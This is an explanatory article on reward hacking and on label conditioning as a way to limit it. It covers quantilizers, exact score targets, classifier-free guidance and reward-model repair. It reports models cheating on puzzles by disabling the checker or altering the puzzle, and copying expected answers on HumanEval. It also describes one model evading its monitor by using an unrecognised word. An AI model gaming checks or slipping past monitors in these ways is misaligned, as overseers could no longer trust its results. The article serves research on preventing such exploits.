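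Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2% (roughly 190) were cheats. Selecting by test result can't remove them, since every successful cheat passes. It removes only failures, which slightly increases the share of cheating.

Training on this set is a form of conditioning on "passed". Right after this training, the models almost never cheated, which is expected because the label was so lenient. Nearly all the original runs had passed, so keeping only those that passed barely changed the mix.

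Cheating rose sharply when the researchers continued with reinforcement learning, using the test result as the main reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was trained on the selected runs first, it went on to cheat on 96% of puzzles. Some models, including Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly cheated. Without the selected runs, only two of eight models learned to cheat. One of these, a small Qwen model, did so by changing the puzzle. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training on the selected runs, almost always disabled the checker, as cheats in those runs had done. The selected runs thus seem to have influenced both how likely the model was to cheat and which exploit it used.

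In another experiment, each model trained on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models trained on more cheats started cheating sooner. Two of the three small models also ended up cheating less with the 5% mixture than with the others. The third eventually cheated on about 80% of puzzles with all three mixtures.

These results suggest that repeated selection is the main danger when exploits are rare and the label is easy to earn. Cheating was near zero after a single round of imitation but became dominant after many rounds of rewarding the same test result. The results don't cover labels that few honest runs earn. On harder puzzles, where o4-mini more often failed to find an answer, cheats would probably have made up a larger share of the passing runs from the start.

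Training on an exploit can also lead to cheating on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of solutions passing the visible tests that a monitoring model flagged as cheating rose from 3% to 38%. These models mostly copied expected answers into their code, which is a different exploit from disabling a checker. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 study that similarly found that training on low-stakes exploits led to new exploits and sometimes to unrelated harmful behavior. An exploit's absence from the data is therefore weaker evidence that a model won't use it when the data contain other exploits.

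Removing the cheats before the first round of training kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method the researchers tried. They could remove every cheat because they could check each answer exactly, which is rarely possible in larger software projects.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tested monitors that missed some of the unwanted behavior. Filtering and reward penalties both reduced the exploits that the monitor could detect but left high rates of those it couldn't. In one experiment, a model trained with penalties consistently wrote "indeed", the only intensifying word that its monitor did not recognize. Reinforcement learning favored that word because it avoided the penalty. Filtering a fixed log wouldn't create new exploits in this way, but any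 that the monitor missed would keep their "passed" label.

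## Whether moderate targets avoid the problem

Asking for a good score instead of the best one limits how common an exploit can become in the output. The limit is useful only if exploits are rare in the data, and several common practices, such as training a model repeatedly on its own output, weaken it. A moderate target can also result in lower-quality output than a stricter one would.

### Three ways to request a high reward

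In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks lists three ways to ask a game-playing model for a high reward:

1. Request a fixed reward that the user would be happy with, such as 100 points. Marks compares this to a satisficer, an agent that accepts any good enough result.
2. Request a percentile of the rewards recorded so far, such as the 95th. If the model's own games join the data and its scores improve, the target rises too. Marks prefers this method and calls it a quantilizer.
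3. Sample from the model with extra weight on high rewards, in proportion to exp(reward). Marks trusts this method least, because a very high reward can make an action likely even if it hardly ever occurs in the data.

They can be compared using the example from the earlier table of exploits, where honest scores average 0, one item in 1,000 is an exploit with a score of around 4, and every exploit has a quality of −1. The honest items returned by each request below have about the same quality.

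| Request | Average quality, honest items only | Share of exploits | Average quality, everything selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 2 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| at least 1.645 | 1.03 | 1.9% | 0.99 |
| weight by exp(2 × score) | 1.00 | 75% | −0.50 |

Exponential weighting does badly here because an item that scores 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores 0. A minimum score weights everything above it equally. Marks also shows that exponential weighting produces the same policy as ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so exponential weighting has the same weakness when scores are heavy-tailed.

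The safety case for conditioning starts from an analogy with pictures. If a program adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. But an image generator asked for a picture captioned "cat" produces a normal-looking cat, because it imitates real pictures. Marks argues that a model imitating high-scoring people would similarly pick up habits that the score doesn't measure. If those people never knocked over a vase, the model probably won't either, even if breaking one earned points. The model also learns from recordings, so it doesn't need to try dangerous actions during training.

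Marks describes these arguments as sketches and lists several weaknesses:

- The model may behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in its data.
- Bad behavior may differ only slightly from good behavior, so a small modeling error could produce it.
- Imitation doesn't rule out a model that has learned hidden goals of its own.
- The method needs tasks that people can demonstrate safely, and a model that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them.

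### How much more common an exploit can become

Jessica Taylor developed the idea of a quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her work with the example of an agent that tries to win as much money as possible on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions that people normally take. Ideal conditioning on "at least t" does the same thing:

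$$p(x \mid U \ge t) = \begin{cases} p(x)/q & \text{if } U(x) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every item that meets the target becomes 1/q times as common, and every other item disappears. For any set B of behaviors, adding up the items gives

$$\Pr(B \mid U \ge t) \le \frac{\Pr(B)}{q}$$

This limit holds whatever the labeler's errors look like, and it can be applied without knowing what the exploits are. It is also close to the true figure in the earlier table. At a target of 1.645, q is 5.1%, so exploits can make up at most 2.0% of the output, and they actually make up 1.9%. At 3.09, the limit is 55% and the actual share is 45%. At 4, the limit is above 100%, so it no longer gives protection.

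Developers who can recognize exploits by inspection can use the limit to choose q. If they check 3,000 random items and find no exploits, they can be about 95% confident that exploits make up less than 0.1% of the data. To keep exploits below 1% of the output, they would then need a label that covers at least 10% of the data.

Average harm has the same limit. If a behavior occurs in one in a million outputs in the base distribution and costs \$1 million each time, its average cost there is \$1 per output. With q at 5%, the average cost can't exceed \$20 per output.

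Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, uses Taylor's results to ask when a quantilizer also guarantees good performance. The main condition is that the score must not underrate items by more than a known amount. In the simplest case it never underrates anything, and it overrates items in the base distribution by k points on average. Then

$$E[V \mid \text{selected}] \ge E[U \mid \text{selected}] - \frac{k}{q}$$

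If k is 0.05, the top 10% of items are overrated by at most 0.5 points on average, and the top 1% by at most 5. When only this much is known about the errors, a quantilizer with a suitable q has the best worst-case guarantee of any strategy.

The guarantee about quality no longer holds if the score can underrate items without limit. The base distribution's quality might then come from a few excellent items with low scores, which selection would remove. Carey proves that a quantilizer's worst-case guarantee is then never the best available. The best guarantee comes from plain imitation, or from maximizing the score if overrating is limited. Real labelers both overrate and underrate items. A toxicity classifier, for example, underrates harmless text in some dialects by flagging it as toxic. The limit on how often an exploit appears still applies with these labelers, but the guarantee about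 quality may not.

### Quantilizers on three small tasks

Carey tested the method on three tasks with a flawed score and a separate measure of true performance:

- In Mountain Car, a driver has to reach a finish line quickly. The flawed score rewards being far to the right.
- In Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot should move forward without falling. The flawed score rewards leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the flawed score is the game's own. True performance subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely and earn points.

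The recordings came from people and covered 901 episodes of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. Carey trained networks to imitate the episodes with the highest flawed scores, with cutoffs ranging from the top 50% to the top 1%. For comparison, Carey also trained networks to imitate all the episodes and reinforcement learning agents to maximize the flawed score.

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the flawed score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers had better true performance. In Hopper, selecting the top 1% clearly improved on plain imitation, but milder selection made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball should have been the best case in theory, since its true performance is never higher than the flawed score. A shortage of data may explain the result, because the top 1% of 380 episodes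 is about four.

These experiments support moderate selection over maximizing a flawed score. They don't show that moderate selection reliably improves on copying ordinary human play. In Hopper, the improvement came from the strictest target.

### A minimum score or an exact one

In the exploit example, a target of at least 2 selects about 4.1% exploits. A target of exactly 2 selects about 0.1%, because it excludes the exploits that score higher. A score of 2 is halfway between the honest average of 0 and the exploit average of 4, so it is equally likely in both groups and selecting for it leaves their proportions unchanged.

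| Request | Share of exploits | Average quality, everything selected |
|---|---|---|
| at least 2 | 4.1% | 1.10 |
| at least 2.326 | 8.7% | 1.13 |
| between 2 and 3 | 0.6% | 1.14 |
| exactly 2 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| exactly 3 | 5.2% | 1.37 |

Asking for a score of exactly 2 gives lower average quality than asking for at least 2, because it also excludes the best honest items. But with an exact target, the user can request a higher score before exploits dominate the output. The best exact target, about 3, gives better output than any minimum score.

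Text models can get part of this benefit by using a band of scores. A developer could tag sentences between the 90th and 99th percentiles as "good" and give everything above them a separate tag. In the example, cutting off scores above 3 removes 9% of the items that score at least 2, but 86% of the exploits among them. *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* considers the same change to a quantilizer and concludes that it would probably make the system safer, though proving this would take many extra assumptions.

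The main assumption is that exploits overshoot the target. Suppose instead that every exploit earns exactly 2.00 points and the labels have two decimal places. Honest items scoring 2.00 make up only 0.05% of all items, and exploits make up 0.1%, so a request for exactly 2.00 returns exploits 65% of the time. A request for at least 2.00 returns them 4% of the time. The 1/q limit still holds, but q is now the share of items with that exact score, which can be tiny even for a moderate score if the scale is fine.

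Exact targets can fail for other reasons too:

- A bounded score may have no room for overshooting. If excellent work and exploits both get a classifier's maximum, an exact request for the maximum can't separate them.
- An agent may be able to use an exploit for a short time and stop at the requested total. A boat could circle in the lagoon just long enough to earn a moderate score.
- The model may not follow its target. Tanaka and colleagues' decision transformer overshot every target by a wide margin, so a request for a moderate score would not have kept it in the moderate range.

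Targets at the top of the scale can also select for luck, which is a separate reason to avoid them. In Russo's example with 100 levers, a threshold of 0.8 improved the policy and a threshold of 0.99 made it worse, even though every score was correct.

### Rules for choosing a target

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual tradeoff: a low target can make a decision transformer imitate mediocre play, while a high one can take it outside its training data. Researchers have proposed several ways to set the target without guessing.

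Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on 41 Atari games, using recordings from every stage of another agent's training. Their model predicts which returns are plausible from the current moment, and the program draws a target R with probability proportional to

$$P(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

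Here P(R) is the model's prediction, R_low and R_high are the ends of the scale, and κ sets how strongly the rule favors high returns. With this rule, the model reached 126% of human performance on a combined measure, compared with 101% for the play in its training data.

This is exponential weighting on a bounded scale. Lee and colleagues set κ to 10, so a return can become at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. If the model gives the top return a probability of 0.1% and otherwise expects a return in the middle of the scale, the rule selects the top return 13% of the time, and it draws a new target at every step of the game. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) restates the rule's assumption that behavior with a higher return is more expert-like. That assumption is false for an exploit. Lee and colleagues also counted every reward as −1, 0 or 1, which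 shrinks a single huge payout like the one from the Qbert bug, but not the total from an exploit that collects many small rewards.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop optimizing. They treat the proxy reward and the true reward as directions in a space that describes how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two directions. Training should stop when

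$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance the policy moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{size of the proxy reward}$$

At first the policy can move straight toward higher proxy reward, so the ratio on the left is high. Later, limits on what a policy can do force it to move at an angle to that direction, and each step gains less proxy reward. Once that angle exceeds 90° − θ, moving further may lower the true reward. If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain per unit of movement falls below half its maximum.

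Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small artificial environments. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. The guarantee does not hold if the developer's limit on the angle is too low.

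The inequality compares any two policies, so a developer could in principle apply it while raising a conditioning target step by step. That would be hard to do with a language model, because the calculation requires the frequency of every action in every situation. The developer would also need an independent check of quality to estimate the angle, and could instead use that check to search for the best target directly.

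Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule in *π∗0.6* to train a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. A second network predicts how much longer the robot needs to finish its task. The researchers use these predictions to calculate each action's advantage, or how much better things went after it than expected. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the robot receives that label while performing a task.

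The researchers set the threshold so that about 30% of the human demonstrations got the positive label in the first stage of training, and usually about 40% of the robot's attempts did in later rounds. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10%. Under the 1/q limit, conditioning on a label that covers 40% of actions makes any single action at most 2.5 times as common on average.

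Training with these lenient labels still produced large gains. Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. In a separate test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time from a starting position in which it had often failed. People judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the measured gains don't depend on the judgments of the network that produced the labels. Amin and colleagues don't report a systematic comparison of thresholds, so stricter labels might have worked better or worse.

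### Hard tasks and common exploits

A moderate target protects against exploits only if they are much rarer than the examples the label covers. If exploits make up 10% of the data and the label covers 20%, up to half the output could be exploits. If exploits are as common as the labeled examples, all of the output could be exploits.

Difficult tasks create the same problem, as in the earlier example of coding runs where most passes involved cheating. Lowering the target doesn't help there, because the only other label is "failed". If one output in a million solves a problem, even a perfect labeler has to select one in a million, so the limit allows a millionfold increase.

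When the labeler has no exploits near the top of its scale, choosing a moderate target lowers quality without any benefit. In the earlier example with normal errors, selecting the top 5% instead of the top 0.1% reduces the gain in average quality by almost 40%.

### Labels on sentences and single actions

If a "good" label covers 5% of sentences, requesting it can make an exploit at most 20 times as common in any one sentence. If the user requests the tag for every sentence, these factors multiply, so an exploit that takes two sentences could become up to 400 times as common, and one that takes three up to 8,000 times. The increase is usually smaller in practice, because harmless sentences tend to follow one another. Once the text has become harmless, the next sentence is likely to be "good" anyway, so requesting the tag changes little.

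The 5% is also an average over the whole dataset, so a label that is lenient overall can be strict for a hostile prompt. If a prompt is abusive and only 0.5% of the likely next sentences would earn the "good" tag, the limit for the next sentence is 200 instead of 20.

An exploit that is rare in any single sentence is more likely to appear somewhere in a long document. If one sentence in 10,000 contains an exploit, a document of 100 sentences has about a 1% chance of including at least one. If the rate per sentence rises 20-fold, that chance rises to 18%.

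For robots, the factors multiply over a sequence of actions. If a label covers 40% of actions, conditioning on it can make a single action at most 2.5 times as likely, but it can make a particular sequence of 20 separately labeled actions up to 2.5²⁰, or about 90 million, times as likely. Real sequences should stay far below this limit, but the lenient threshold by itself guarantees almost nothing about the robot's behavior over a whole task.

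### Repeated rounds on the model's own output

A percentile target becomes stricter each time a model trains on its own output, as in Quark. If the model learns perfectly and each round uses only its newest output, three rounds of training on the top 5% select the top 0.0125% of the original output, and an exploit can become up to 8,000 times as common.

Marks suggests keeping a fixed share of the original human data in every round, such as half. This slows the process but doesn't stop it, because the model's own output scores higher than most of the human data and still makes up most of the top 5%. Under the same assumptions, three rounds with half human data select about the top 0.05% of the original output, and the limit is about 2,100.

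A fixed minimum score is safer over many rounds than the percentile target that Marks prefers, because it sets a firmer limit. If luck plays no part in the scores, every output meets the fixed target after the first round, so repeating the request changes nothing. The fixed target also stops the model from improving further.

Marks also proposes an experiment that would train a model to summarize text using a fixed reward model. Earlier work found that optimizing against such a reward model produced summaries people disliked. Marks expects exponential weighting to fail similarly and asks whether a percentile target would do better.

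Amin and colleagues limit drift differently, by retraining the robot model in each round from its original pretrained version instead of the latest one. This discards changes that have built up in the network, but the robot's earlier attempts stay in the data, so a habit that keeps getting positive labels can still become more common.

### Guidance that strengthens a label

Some systems push the model toward a label more strongly than plain conditioning does. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, study a method called classifier-free guidance, in which the same network predicts actions with and without the label and the program exaggerates the difference. The ideal result is

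$$p_w(x) \propto p(x)\; p(\text{label} \mid x)^w$$

where w is the strength of the guidance. Plain conditioning has w = 1. The user can change w after training, which makes it easy to tune.

If every item's label is certain, p(label | x) is always 0 or 1 and raising it to a power changes nothing. Frans and colleagues note this about their own labels, but found that stronger guidance still improved performance up to a point and then made it worse. A likely reason is that, in practice, a network often gives labels probabilities between 0 and 1.

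When labels are uncertain, strong guidance can exceed the 1/q limit. Suppose one item in 1,000 is an exploit that always earns the "good" label, while each honest item has a 50% chance of earning it. Plain conditioning doubles the exploit's share to 0.2%. A guidance weight of w = 5 raises it to 3%, and w = 10 raises it to 51%. The label still covers half the data, but the exploit's share grows because stronger guidance puts more weight on the items that earn the label most reliably.

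Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance could push the robot toward the edge of the behavior it had learned and make its movements too aggressive. They relied mainly on the threshold to control selection and used only moderate guidance, with strengths of about 1.5 to 2.5.

### Repairing the label

Developers can also try to make the best label more accurate instead of avoiding it. One way is to mark suspected exploits with a separate tag and ask for a high score without that tag. Suppose a detector in the exploit example catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest items, whatever their scores.

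| Target | Share of exploits, score only | Share of exploits, score and no flag | Average quality, score only | Average quality, score and no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 2 | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| at least 3.09 | 45% | 8% | 0.48 | 1.47 |
| at least 4 | 94% | 62% | −0.81 | 0.17 |

The detector raises the best minimum score from about 2.3 to about 3, and the output at that setting is better than at any target without a detector. The strictest target is still unsafe, because the exploits the detector misses outnumber the honest items. A separate tag also can't help when no honest item reached the requested score. A log of Qbert games contains no example of a million points without the bug, so a model asked for that score without the bug has to extrapolate.

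Two training methods from 2025 use instructions in place of tags. Inoculation prompting takes training examples that may contain an unwanted behavior and adds an instruction to do it, such as to pass the tests by any means. People then use the model without that instruction. The aim is for the model to treat the exploit as a response to the instruction instead of as its default behavior. Recontextualization collects responses to prompts that discourage exploits, then trains the model on them with prompts that permit exploits. If a response still contains an exploit, the model doesn't learn it as a response to a prompt that discouraged it.

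Neither method requires the developer to find every exploit, which is an advantage over a detector. But the model still learns the exploit, so a prompt that resembles the training instruction could trigger it. A request for a record score might have the same effect if only exploits had earned such scores in training.

The labeler can also improve. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find bad responses that a reward model rates highly, rewarding it for responses that scored well with the reward model under attack and badly with a second one. Human judges confirmed that 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks on three leading reward models succeeded. One reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

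For conditioning, the danger from such a weakness depends on how often the text that triggers it occurs in the base distribution. Gibberish in the middle of an answer is probably rare in a chat model's output, but text without punctuation is common on the web. A developer who labeled web pages with the third reward model could therefore give many of them the best label by mistake.

The researchers added about 1,000 of these bad responses to the reward model's training data as examples to reject, retrained it and repeated the search. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning with the repaired reward model could run two to three times as long before quality began to fall. The best quality reached during training improved only slightly in the controlled experiment, so the repair mostly made strict optimization safer. It also tripled the amount of computation needed.

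Combining reward models takes fewer resources. A developer can average the scores of several models, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement predicted low quality well for the bad responses from their search, with a correlation of −0.70 between disagreement and quality. For ordinary responses the correlation was only −0.05, so a penalty there mostly adds noise. They cite earlier work in which combined reward models slowed exploitation but didn't prevent it.

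Both approaches miss exploits that every reward model overrates, because these score highly however the developer combines the models. Such shared errors are likely when the models learned from the same human ratings. A label that covers a large share of the data still limits how common these exploits can become.
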